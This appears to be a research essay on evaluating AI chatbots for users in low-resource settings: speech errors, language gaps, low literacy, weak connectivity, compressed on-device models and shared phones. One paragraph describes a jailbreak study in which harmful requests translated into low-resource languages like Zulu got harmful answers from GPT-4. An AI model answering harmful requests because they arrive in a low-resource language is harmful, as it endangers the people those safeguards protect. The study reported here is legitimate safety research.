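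Speech recognition can be unreliable even for users who speak English. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), leading recognisers with error rates below 10% on standard English tests had rates of 20–40% or more on African-accented English. For Bambara, a language of Mali, *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports error rates between 107% and 123% for the five versions of Whisper it covers. Rates above 100% mean that the recognisers added words nobody had said.

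When a question depends on particular words, an average error rate can make a recogniser look more useful than it is. Suppose a question depends on two words, such as a symptom and when it began, and the recogniser gets each one right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right in only 49% of questions (0.7 × 0.7). The table below applies the same calculation to Gemini 3 Flash's results in *AfriVox-v2*. The last column is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats every word as equally likely to be misheard and ignores the effect of extra words.

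| Language | Word error rate | Questions in which two decisive words both survive |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.6% | 85% |
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5% | 70% |
| Yoruba | 29.6% | 50% |
| Akan | 45.6% | 30% |
| Fulani | 72.9% | 7% |

The Fulani figure is especially uncertain because the benchmark lists only 46 sentences in that language. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a noisy line or a strong accent affects the whole recording. If each of the two key words in a question has a 70% chance of being recognized correctly, both are correct in 70% of questions when the errors always occur together, and in 40% when they never do.

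The words that matter most, such as numbers and names, may also be harder to recognise than ordinary ones. Sahara-v2's error rate was 16.1% on general topics, 20.3% on sentences containing numbers and 23.1% on sentences containing names. These rates count every word in the sentence, so they do not show how often the recogniser got the number or name itself wrong.

Some transcription errors do no harm, so the word error rate does not equal the share of questions misunderstood. The best Bambara system got only 13% of characters wrong, and its word error rate was higher partly because recognisers struggle to tell where one Bambara word ends and the next begins. A person or a good language model could still understand many of those transcripts. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the final answer addresses what the person asked.

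Mixing languages can produce errors that are harder to notice. Hindi speakers often use the English word "mushroom", pronouncing it roughly as "mushraum". In one of the farm-advice services, the speech recogniser wrote this as the similar-sounding *machchharon*, which the translation model turned into "mosquitoes". The system then searched its library for the wrong thing and gave an irrelevant answer. Spelling variation caused similar errors. Hindi speakers may write the word for paddy as *dhaan* or *dhan*, and two of the best translation systems translated some of these spellings as "money". Because of such problems, Pant and colleagues would require developers to test speech systems with mixed languages, background noise and several types of phone, and to publish the result for the worst-served group.

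Dialects and smaller regional languages cause even more difficulty. The five services worked reasonably well in English, Hindi and Swahili, but Collis and colleagues found that speech and translation tools were often too poor to offer a service in languages such as Gikuyu in Kenya or Bhojpuri in Bihar.

### ASHABot in Rajasthan

A field study in India gives some idea of how much these errors matter compared with a model's medical mistakes. For *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) built a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs, community health workers who get three to four weeks of initial training and visit households in their villages. The bot accepts typed or spoken Hindi, searches a library of government guidelines and training manuals, and uses GPT-4 to write an answer. If the library has no answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to nurse-midwives, who supervise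 the ASHAs.

In a pilot, staff of the partner organisation asked 374 questions. They marked only nine answers as inaccurate, but the bot replied "I don't know" to 75 questions, mainly because of translation and transcription errors. For example, it translated "ASHA", which is also the Hindi word for hope, as "hope", and transcribed Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna". The bot therefore failed more often because of language errors than factual ones. The language errors were also relatively safe, since a health worker who gets no answer knows to ask someone else.

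Before the main study, the team gave GPT-4 both the original Hindi and the English translation of each question, and added a small dictionary of words the speech recogniser often got wrong. They also made the bot show the transcript when it couldn't answer a spoken question, so the user could see what had gone wrong. In one later question, the recogniser confused *saans* (breath) with *saas* (mother-in-law), so a baby appeared to have a "slow mother-in-law". GPT-4 identified the likely error and answered the question about slow breathing. An error rate for the recogniser alone would have counted that word as a failure.

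Twenty ASHAs had access to the bot for 107 days in 2024. They sent 1,761 messages, though one woman sent 555 of them and two sent none. The ASHAs sent 1,040 of the messages by tapping follow-up questions that the bot suggested, 470 by voice and only 251 by typing. Some of the women found Hindi spelling difficult, and the suggested questions let them avoid both typing and speech recognition. A benchmark that assumes users write their own questions would therefore misdescribe most of these exchanges. But a benchmark based on these exchanges would underrepresent problems that the bot's suggestions didn't cover, because most of the messages were suggested questions.

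The bot answered "I don't know" to 264 of the 1,612 messages it classed as clinical, or about 16%. The figure in the pilot was 20%, but the users and questions were different, so the changes may not explain the fall. When the bot asked ASHAs whether an answer had helped, 95.7% of responses were positive. This is a proxy outcome, and a user may not know that an answer is wrong.

All 18 ASHAs the researchers interviewed knew Hindi, and 15 had at least a twelfth-grade education. Most also spoke Mewari, a regional language the bot did not support. The study therefore provides good evidence about people who can read but find typing awkward, but much less about people who cannot read at all.

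### Whether the answer is worse in another language

Even with a perfect transcript, a model may give a worse answer in a language that was rare in its training data. The ASHABot team found little sign of this for Hindi. GPT-4 replied "I don't know" 32 times when given the questions in Hindi, 35 times when given English translations, and 32 times when given both. But this test measured only how often the bot answered, not how good its answers were, and Hindi has far more written text than most of the languages in *WaxalNet*.

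Translation into English can compensate for a model's weakness in a language but cannot supply missing local knowledge. Collis and colleagues report that most high-quality, up-to-date farming information exists only in English, and that some of it omits important local crops or lacks practical advice for the region. A model can translate this material perfectly and still give a farmer advice that does not fit the local soil or climate.

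Safety behaviour can also vary by language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated GPT-4's replies back. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the low-resource languages they tried, but it almost never did so for the English originals. Passing a safety test in English was therefore not evidence that the model would behave the same way in Zulu. The researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would receive dangerous advice.

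The GPT-4 results are years old, and developers have since had time to extend knowledge and safety training to more languages. The size of the gap in current models is therefore uncertain, and it probably differs a great deal between Hindi and a language such as Ikposo. Measuring the gap requires someone who can judge the answers in each language, and the usual scoring method may not be reliable for this.

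### Whether the scoring works in other languages

Many benchmarks, like HealthBench, use a language model to judge replies. In early studies in English, strong models agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, but a model that is weak in a language is likely to be a weak judge of it too. It might give credit to a reply that sounds fluent but contains the wrong dose. If the judge and the model under test have similar training data, they may share a misunderstanding, and the score will be too high.

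*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys how researchers have dealt with this. Its search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, returned 650 papers that mention language models as judges in the title or abstract. Only 49 of these also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of the 49 used a model as a judge. The search would have missed a paper whose abstract named a language such as Yoruba without using one of these terms, so the true number is probably higher, but the imbalance is large.

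The survey also finds that researchers often check an AI judge against human ratings in only a few languages and then trust it in others. Verdicts can change with the language of the instructions, and judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages. Most of the 33 papers used only one judge model. One paper excluded from the survey had avoided AI judges because they were unreliable in low-resource languages.

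Evaluators can check an AI judge by having fluent speakers mark a sample of replies in each language and comparing their marks with the judge's. This is expensive for medical questions, because the markers need to know both the language and the medicine. Evaluators are most tempted to use AI judges where such people are scarce, which is also where the judges' errors are hardest to detect.

Human ratings can also have a language bias. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous replies. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats linked to the Arena. English accounted for 76.3% of the prompts, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the prompts, compared with 19.4% of users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

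These figures show that an overall ranking from such data would mostly reflect answers in English. Most of the voters may not have been native English speakers, though, since many people write to chatbots in a second language. The conversations date from 2023, so the Arena's current mix of languages may differ.

Zahra and colleagues also audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, all in English. They counted 362 questions about the Global South, of which 128 concern Colombia. The team traced 117 of the Colombian questions, which all ask when a municipality was founded, to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South accounts for 5.4% of the benchmark. A count of countries or regions would have made the benchmark's coverage look broader than it is.

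The audit's claim that every SimpleQA question requires English-language sources is weaker, because every question scored 1 on this measure, which the audit's scale defines as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". Two raters also agreed poorly on three of the audit's six measures, including whether a question left out the Global South or presented it through a colonial lens. The counts of languages and Colombian towns do not depend on those judgements, so they are more reliable.

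### When the user cannot follow a correct answer

Long before language models, researchers in information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D) studied how people who cannot read use computers. Indrani Medhi, Aman Sagar and Kentaro Toyama worked with domestic workers in Bangalore on a job-search program that replaced text with drawings and spoken explanations. In *Text-Free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semi-Literate Users* (2007), they report that the participants strongly preferred it to a version with text.

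Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues later compared three designs for mobile banking in *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (2011): text, spoken dialogue, and pictures with recorded speech. Participants preferred the other two to text. They completed more tasks with the pictures and speech, but were faster and needed less help with the spoken dialogue. A voice chatbot is most like the spoken dialogue, so adding speech to a text chatbot may not be the best design for every task.

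*Some Evidence for the Impact of Limited Education on Hierarchical User Interface Navigation* (Medhi, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2013) found that people with less education had more trouble finding items in nested menus, even when the menus contained no text. Schooling teaches people to read, but also to sort things into categories and follow abstract instructions. A chatbot avoids nested menus, but a reply with several conditions ("if the fever lasts more than three days, unless...") makes similar demands on the listener. Someone who hears the reply also has to remember it, whereas the ASHAs could reread their messages, which they valued.

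Numbers can be a barrier even for people who read well. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. An app recorded how they used their phones and paid them according to a simple formula, much as lending apps in Kenya use phone records to set credit limits. The researchers offered some participants money if the app classified them as high earners. They planned to show the formula to some participants and hide it from others, but focus groups had difficulty with decimals and with operations such as standard deviation. *Technology for Development* (Bjorkegren and Blumenstock, 2023) describes the difficulty as being with negative numbers and fractions.

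The team therefore limited each formula to three simple behaviours and rounded the amounts to whole numbers. If an amount would have rounded to zero, they changed the unit, so 0.4 shillings per text message would become 4 shillings per 10 messages. They also added a calculator to the app. In weeks when participants saw the formula for high earners, they made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in ordinary weeks. The formula rewarded both changes, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out chance. The experiment shows that the explanations needed simplifying, but it is only weak evidence that the simpler versions worked.

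About 83% of these participants chose to receive their messages in English only, and all could travel to a research centre, so they were not an especially disadvantaged group. If people like them struggle with decimals, many users may find it hard to act on a correct medical reply that mentions 2.5 ml of syrup or a 0.5% risk. But the Nairobi study did not test medical advice, and people may understand a familiar quantity such as half a tablet better than a fraction in a payment formula.

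In a survey of more than 800 farmers using the five AI advice services in Kenya and Bihar, 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so. Satisfaction was still high, and women were more likely than men to recommend the services. About 30% of respondents had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, a far larger share than among smallholder farmers in general, so the share who struggle would probably be higher in a representative sample. The survey also missed people who never became users because a service did not understand their language.

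The non-profit Digital Green redesigned one of the five services, FarmerChat (also written Farmer.Chat), in response to such difficulties. It had initially offered the service through the messaging app Telegram, but found that typing or recording a question put off many rural users, especially at first, and that they took more readily to pictures and videos they could tap. It moved the service to an Android app that let people browse before asking anything. As with ASHABot's suggested questions, many users found it easier to choose a question than to compose one.

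Even educated users may not know how to compose a question. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock describe a pilot of a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, where many teachers could not at first phrase questions that produced useful answers. Some became regular users after training and practice. A speech test in which volunteers describe a picture would not reveal this problem, because the researchers have already chosen the topic.

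### Are better voice and translation models removing the problem?

Speech recognition and translation are likely to improve a lot. Fine-tuning reduced the average error rate in *WaxalNet* by about 21 points, and a single model for all 19 languages did only about one point worse than 19 separate ones. Gemini 3 Flash already recognises Swahili nearly as well as good recognisers handle standard English. Newer models can also take in speech and produce an answer without a separate transcript or translation, which removes some of the steps where one word can be mistaken for another. When pilot users found ASHABot's Hindi "too pure", the team asked the partner organisation to rate 26 replies translated both by a conventional service and by GPT-4. GPT-4's translations were rated somewhat easier to understand, so the team switched to it.

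But the improvements depend on having recordings in the language. Olufemi and colleagues found that neither training on other African languages nor giving a model a few examples could substitute for training on the language itself. Ikposo's error rate was still 69% after fine-tuning. The most accurate fine-tuned model also ran four to five times slower than real time on a single processor thread, which limits its use offline on cheap devices.

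Public test scores may also overstate how much models have improved in use. Gemini 3 Flash made fewer errors on unscripted Swahili and Kinyarwanda than on older recordings, mostly of people reading aloud, although spontaneous speech is normally harder. Awobade and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on the unscripted recordings or similar material. A speech recogniser can therefore score well on a public collection of podcasts and interviews and still do badly with a farmer on a poor phone line.

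Better speech technology helps most when users have a clear question and can understand a spoken answer. It helps less when they do not know what to ask or cannot work out a dose from a decimal. A relative or health worker who reads or types for the user can sometimes help with both problems. Without that help, the chatbot has to use simpler numbers and shorter instructions. Evaluators can find out whether these work only by asking listeners what they understood and what they would do next.

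## What changes when the connection is poor and the device is weak?

Evaluators usually run a benchmark on data-centre hardware or over a fast link to it. Every question arrives complete, the power stays on, and software waits for slow replies and resends failed requests. A teacher or nurse using the same chatbot may have a weak signal, a little prepaid data and a half-charged phone, so some messages never arrive. They may also get a smaller or cheaper model than the one tested, because that one costs too much or does not fit on the phone.

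Network coverage is a poor guide to whether people have a usable connection. In Sierra Leone, 93% of people had 2G coverage in 2022, 83% had 3G and 50% had 4G, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023). 2G is enough for calls and texts but very slow for data. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 34% of the country's secondary schools and 6% of its primary schools had electricity in 2020. It also cites a 2022 survey in which 77% of African internet users said that something limited their use. Of those, 66% named the cost of data, while 11% gave the network as the main problem.

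### What existing benchmarks leave out

Pant and colleagues compared what benchmarks for speech, chat and vision systems measure with what these systems need to work in the field. The table gives their main findings.

| Type of system | What existing benchmarks cover | What evaluators still need to test |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Many languages, background noise, distorted sound | Different microphones, delay on the device, dropped connections, use offline |
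| Chat and search | General ability, use of retrieved documents, incomplete search results | Low bandwidth, timeouts and retries, out-of-date local data, handover to a person |
| Vision | Blur, noise and image compression | Low light, different phone cameras, unusable photographs, what staff do when an image fails |

Existing benchmarks cover damaged inputs better than broken connections. A researcher can add noise to a recording or blur a photograph and rerun the usual test, but testing a timeout also requires the app and the network. Reporting the average delay is also not enough, so Pant and colleagues want developers to report how long the slowest 5% of replies take on the phones people will use.

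Their evidence from the field is thin. They describe systems in India that screen for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, from speech and coughs. Accuracy held steady in controlled tests, but predictions became less reliable with the noise, microphones and recording habits at field sites. They give no figures for this drop in reliability. Poor connections can also disrupt image-based screening, as slow uploads did in Thai eye clinics.

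### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each exchange, meaning one message from the user and one reply, fails with probability p, and the user gives up after a failure. If failures are independent, the chance of completing a consultation of n exchanges is:

chance of completing = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exchange has a 5% chance of failing, about 74% of six-exchange consultations finish (0.95⁶). If the chance is 10%, 53% finish.

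| Exchanges needed | 2% fail | 5% fail | 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 86% | 73% |
| 6 | 89% | 74% | 53% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |

These failure rates are illustrations, not measurements, and real users often try again. If everyone resends each failed message once, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the share who finish rises from 53% to 94%. But resending doesn't help during a power cut or after the data bundle runs out. These failures also cluster. If one conversation in ten has no connection at all and the rest have a perfect one, 90% finish. Evaluators therefore need to count completed conversations directly, because they can't tell from the average failure rate per message how many people complete a consultation.

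When the connection is poor, the end of a conversation is the part most likely to be lost. A careful consultation often begins with the symptoms, moves on to questions, and ends with advice on where to go and which signs mean the patient should seek help sooner. If each exchange has a 10% chance of failing and there are no retries, 90% of users receive the first reply but only 53% receive the sixth. For the diabetic patient who had skipped insulin, a question about long-term illness in the fourth exchange would reach 66% of users. The early self-care advice that Hua and colleagues observed is more dangerous here, because a user who loses the connection after the first reply has only the reassuring part.

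Interviewing users first made Google's SymptomAI more accurate, but it puts the conclusion at the end, where a dropped connection can cut it off. One compromise is to give a short list of danger signs before the interview. Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, set a similar rule for a Nigerian maternal-health assistant. If a message suggests an emergency, the instruction to get care must come before any background or non-essential questions. They scored complete answers, so their study does not show how much this order helps when the connection drops.

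Limits on message length can have the same effect within a single reply. A standard SMS holds 160 characters, or 70 in scripts such as Hindi's Devanagari. The average reply from TheTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, has about 800 characters and would need six linked text messages. WhatsApp allows much longer messages, but TheTeacher.AI splits some replies into parts, and the teacher has to answer "Continue" to see the next one. If a medical chatbot did this, a warning in the last paragraph might never reach the user, although a benchmark would give the chatbot full credit for it.

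### Two services that suit weak connections

The chatbot TheTeacher.AI appears as an ordinary WhatsApp contact and replies in plain text. Björkegren and colleagues analysed 40,350 messages that 469 teachers sent over 17 months. The average reply used 0.80 kilobytes of data, while loading one page from a web search used 2,499 kilobytes, about 3,100 times as much. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because the team counted only the text of its replies but everything that a web page transmitted. Even if WhatsApp's overhead made each reply ten times larger, the web page would still use about 300 times as much data.

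At local data prices, loading 1,000 web pages cost $2.41. A thousand chatbot replies cost $0.30 in 2024, down from $30.70 in early 2022. Nearly all of the $0.30 was OpenAI's charge for running the model, and the data cost less than a tenth of a cent. Most of the data saving comes from sending short plain text instead of web pages, so a chatbot inside a data-heavy app or website might save much less.

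The replies also compared well with search results. Twenty-five teachers from around the world rated answers to 100 of the questions without knowing their source. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web pages. The comparison put web search at a disadvantage, since people normally compare several results. Use was modest, with the median teacher using the chatbot on about one day a month and about a quarter of teachers still active each month by the end. The study did not measure whether lessons improved or pupils learned more.

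About two-thirds of the teachers' messages began a new conversation, so most conversations were very short. If 10% of exchanges fail, a question that needs only one exchange is answered 90% of the time, so the service is much less fragile than a consultation that needs six. WhatsApp does not remove the other obstacles, though. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (2026) reports that teachers in a Cameroon pilot rated a WhatsApp chatbot above an online form, but that poor connections, prepaid data costs and the need for both English and French hindered it.

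There is better evidence of a benefit from Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Rising Academies, a school network, built it with more than 500 short lessons. Each lesson gives a brief explanation and then practice questions, and a student who gets stuck receives a hint, then a worked solution. Language models interpret the student's typed answers and allow some open conversation about goals and study habits. The lessons suit a weak connection because a lost message can disrupt as little as one practice question.

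Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested Rori in 11 of the network's schools in Ghana (*Effective and Scalable Math Support*, 2024). They randomly assigned five schools to use it and six to continue as usual. Students in the Rori schools had a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. Over about seven months, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.13 points, compared with 2.12 in the other schools. The effect size was 0.36 standard deviations, which is large for an educational programme. The team estimates that Rori could cost as little as $5 per student a year.

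The gain is encouraging but uncertain. The researchers randomised schools but analysed the results as though they had randomised individual students, which makes a trial of 11 schools look more precise than it is. About 30% of students in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20% in the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. If they would also have gained less from Rori, the estimated gain is too high. The other schools had no extra mathematics during study hall, so part of the gain may come from the practice rather than the chatbot.

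The schools also supplied phones, a fixed time and teachers who could deal with technical problems. The trial therefore shows that a simple tutor can help with this support, but not whether it would help students who had to find a phone and pay for data themselves.

### The model tested and the model served

People in poor places often can't afford the models that companies advertise. In 2023 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or 52% of Sierra Leone's monthly GDP per person. Free plans often limit access to the best model or substitute a smaller one, and charities that pay for each reply also have a reason to choose cheap models. TheTeacher.AI used GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout the study and later moved to GPT-4o mini, a low-cost model, so a benchmark score for OpenAI's best model would not have measured the performance these teachers were getting.

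An offline assistant needs a model small enough to fit in the phone's memory. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, measured how this limit affects answer quality while developing an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant's model has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Ren compared it with larger models on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses and 1,209 HealthBench items, using another language model to grade the answers.

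On the Kenyan cases, the phone model's answers included 33% of the facts that experts expected, and 16% of its answers could have caused harm. Models of around 30 billion parameters, which need a server, included up to 47% of the facts, and 6–9% of their answers could have caused harm. HealthBench scores were about five times higher for these models than for the phone model, rising from roughly 0.05 to 0.26. Larger models did no better, so replacing the largest model with a medium-sized one may reduce quality little. Giving the phone model passages from clinical guidelines lowered its share of expected facts to 28%.

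HealthBench was also a poor guide to which small model was safer. Gemma 3n, a similar-sized alternative from Google, scored 0.110 on it, against 0.038 for the newer Gemma 4 model that Ren chose. But on the Kenyan cases, the judge flagged 11 dangerous answers from Gemma 3n and only one from Gemma 4. A second AI model reviewed these answers and classed about ten of the 11 as real errors, including a syphilis dose about a tenth of the correct size, and the one from Gemma 4 as a false alarm. No clinician has confirmed these verdicts. Penalties for bad content hardly varied between models on HealthBench, so the score mainly rewarded more complete answers.

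### How compression works

Developers can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. A model normally uses 16 bits for each parameter. The simplest method, which Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, describe, divides each parameter w by a step size Δ and rounds the result to a whole number:

stored number = round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = largest absolute parameter ÷ (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

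Here N is the number of bits. To use the model, the software multiplies the stored number by Δ. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.70. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.70 ÷ 7, or 0.10, so a parameter of 0.34 is stored as 3 and restored as 0.30, while a parameter of 0.04 becomes zero. With 3 bits, Δ is about 0.23, and 0.34 is restored as 0.23.

One unusually large parameter makes the rounding steps coarser for all the others, so developers often give each group of, say, 128 parameters its own step size. Better methods also run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding to preserve its output on that text. This process, called calibration, often uses only English text. *Offline AI Modules* (Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami, 2026) reports that a common 4-bit format shrinks a 3-billion-parameter model from about 6 GB to 1.9 GB.

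### Does compression hurt some languages more?

Compressing a model to 4 bits usually does modest damage. In Ren's tests, all in English, the phone model included 33% of expected facts at 4 bits and 32% at 16 bits, with harm rates of about 16% and 15%. This model's small size affected its results far more than compression did.

Automatic tests may miss some of the quality lost to compression. Marchisio and colleagues compressed a 103-billion-parameter model to 4 bits and found average falls of 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese on automatic tests. When human raters compared replies to harder prompts, the falls were 16.6% and 16.0%. The human figures are a different measure. They mean that the compressed model won about 42% of comparisons, instead of the 50% expected from two equal models. The automatic tests showed larger losses in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, but the human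 ratings did not follow that pattern. Raters' choices on the same prompts showed a fall of 7.4% in English and 4.6% in Korean.

Stronger compression of small models does much more harm. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) compressed two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits, using English text for calibration. For one of the models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 1.35-fold in English, 2.73-fold in Hindi and 4.37-fold in Arabic.

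After compression, the same model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. Both scores fell by 22 to 23 points, but guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, so the compressed model scored about 17 points above chance in English and only about 3 points above it in Korean.

Thomas repaired part of the damage by training a small correction for each language, which took less than 20 minutes. For this model, the correction reversed about 63% of the increase in perplexity in languages other than English, but only 28% of the loss in accuracy. Calibrating on several languages might prevent some of the damage. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) tested this on two models and ten languages but measured only perplexity, which Thomas's results suggest is a poor guide to accuracy. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does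 Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss in other languages for a model with 70 billion parameters, and no significant benefit from calibrating in them. Larger models probably have more spare capacity to absorb rounding errors.

Evidence for African languages is sparser. Afariogun and colleagues tested three small models in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English. The best one identified the topic of news articles correctly in 89.2% of cases after 4-bit compression, and accuracy stayed stable across formats. But choosing a topic is much easier than writing medical advice, and Marchisio and colleagues found that compression harmed harder tasks, such as mathematics, the most. The topic result therefore doesn't show that a compressed model can answer a health question in Hausa.

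### Running a model on the phone

An offline model avoids lost messages and data charges, but it depends on the phone's memory, processor and battery. Okenla and colleagues compared two models for their maternal-health assistant, Gemma 4 E2B and the smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B. Qwen took about half as long to reply and used at most 1.7 GB of memory, compared with Gemma's 4.2 GB. But in conversations of three to ten turns, Qwen was much worse at using what the user had said earlier, scoring 2.18 out of 4 against Gemma's 3.89. A test of single questions would not have detected this weakness, which could matter if a woman mentions early in the conversation how many weeks pregnant she is.

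The team chose Gemma, and their clinicians accepted 147 of its 150 answers to single questions. On a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory, Gemma answered all nine offline test requests, in a median of 14.3 seconds. On a simulated 4 GB phone, the system shut Gemma down as it started, and Qwen had not finished its first full answer after ten minutes. Ren had listed 4 GB as the minimum for the same Gemma model, based on its published memory needs. A phone that meets the listed minimum may therefore still fail to run the model.

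Ren's assistant took a median of 43 seconds per answer on the main processor of a high-end tablet. Cheaper devices would be slower. Ren did not measure battery use, which matters for a midwife who cannot recharge the device during a shift. The assistant works only in English, although its intended users speak Swahili.

Whether a small offline model is better than a large online one depends on the connection and the length of the conversation. In Ren's Kenyan cases, the best server models included 47% of expected facts and the phone model included 33%. If a failed request provides no facts, the server model provides more facts on average as long as more than about 70% of requests succeed (33 ÷ 47). With a 10% failure rate, it would provide 42% of the facts for a single question, but only 25% if the user had to complete six exchanges first. This comparison is rough because the Kenyan cases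 were single questions and small models may do worse in longer conversations. It also leaves out potentially harmful answers, which the phone model gave about twice as often and would give regardless of the connection.

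## What changes when a phone is shared?

When a phone is shared, the person typing a question may not be the person who needs the answer, and someone else may open the same account an hour later. Most chatbot evaluations don't account for either possibility. Researchers at Krea University in India call this the formalism trap in GxD hub's *A Gender-Intentional Framework for Evaluating AI-based Solutions in India's Development Sector* (2026). Evaluators assume that each user is literate and alone, so their engagement figures don't show when a device is shared.

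The framework divides evaluation into four stages and describes a typical mistake at each. When testing the model, evaluators treat accuracy as neutral even though some groups, such as women from disadvantaged castes and tribes, are under-represented. When testing the product, they fall into the formalism trap. When studying users, they overlook people giving up their own practical knowledge in favour of the AI's. When assessing impact, they often start after deployment and mistake efficiency for better livelihoods. It makes sense to place the assumption of a solo user at the product stage, because testing the model alone can't show who is using the phone. But the framework offers only concepts and questions, and doesn't estimate how much sharing changes a result. Most of the evidence on sharing comes from studies of ordinary phone use, so applying it to chatbots takes some inference.

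### Using a phone through someone else

In intermediated use, one person operates a device for, or together with, someone who cannot operate or read it. *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010) identified three forms of it in two Bangalore slums. Sambasivan's doctoral thesis, *Production of Use* (2012), gives a fuller account of the fieldwork, for which she spent 110 hours with 22 domestic workers.

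| Form | What the helper does | Example from Bangalore |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate enabling | Enters the request | Sushila, who never went to school, had her employer find her daughter's number in the phone, dial it and end the call. |
| Proximate translation | Interprets the output | Mythili had her 12-year-old daughter read out a text message, which said she had five rupees of credit left. |
| Surrogate usage | Does both | Lakshmi looked up cricket scores on her computer at a call centre and phoned them through to her brother. |

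Surrogate use also included looking up health information. Sharanya, who worked for a local charity, looked up reproductive problems on medical websites, printed the pages and read them aloud to a group of women. If she had used a chatbot, its records would have shown one fluent, literate user with an unusually wide range of health problems.

The women chose their helpers with care. Gauri, 52, went to her eight-year-old grandson for help with her mobile phone and to an educated neighbour for help with the video player. Shankaramma, 65, let her grandson or daughter dial for her, but she didn't let her neighbour, who might overhear and spread rumours. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may therefore never ask it because she has no suitable helper, and conversation records cannot show that the question went unasked.

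The fieldwork is more than fifteen years old. Many of the women sought help because they could not read, and a chatbot that listens and speaks could now remove some of that need. But women also sought help because they lacked confidence with devices or had no phone of their own. Better speech recognition would not change phone ownership, and only eight of the 22 women owned a phone, compared with 18 of their husbands.

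### The helper as part of the system

A helper can change the question before it reaches the model, and the answer before it reaches the person who needs it. A son typing for his mother might leave out a symptom because she was too embarrassed to tell him about it, or he might misread a dose. He might also add her age and medicines, answer the chatbot's follow-up questions, and notice when a reply makes no sense.

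A helper who questions a model on someone's behalf can get better answers from it and still leave that person worse informed. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a model answers 80% of clear questions correctly and 50% of muddled ones. Someone who asks clearly 30% of the time gets a correct answer 59% of the time (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50). A helper who asks clearly 70% of the time raises this to 71%. If the helper passes on 95% of those correct answers accurately, the person hears a correct answer 67% of the time. If the helper passes on only 75% accurately, the figure is 53%, which is lower than the 59% from asking alone.

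Sambasivan observed both benefits and losses when helpers found information for other people, but measured neither. Helpers gave people access to information they could not have reached alone, and bystanders often learned it too. Some information was lost along the way, especially when the helper found it elsewhere and had to bring it home. Printed pages preserved more than phone calls or word of mouth.

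Studies of AI tools for ASHAs, India's community health workers, suggest that helpers do not always correct a chatbot's mistakes. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites earlier research in which ASHAs tended to accept AI answers uncritically, including wrong ones. A family may then trust the wrong answer more because it comes from a health worker they know. In *Designing Around Stigma*, by contrast, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) found that young women in Lahore often checked a menstrual-health chatbot's replies with other people or on Google. Those users were college students asking for themselves, and only 13 tried the chatbot, so the two groups are hard to compare.

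Helpers may also use a tool for something its developers never tested. The chatbot in *We Are Tired of Explaining* plays a villager so that ASHAs can practise difficult conversations. Of the 16 who completed a session, 14 commented favourably on its realism or ease of use. Two ASHAs proposed playing the simulated villager's voice to a reluctant family member during a home visit. A convincing voice is useful in training, but a relative who hears it at home might mistake the invented villager for a real one.

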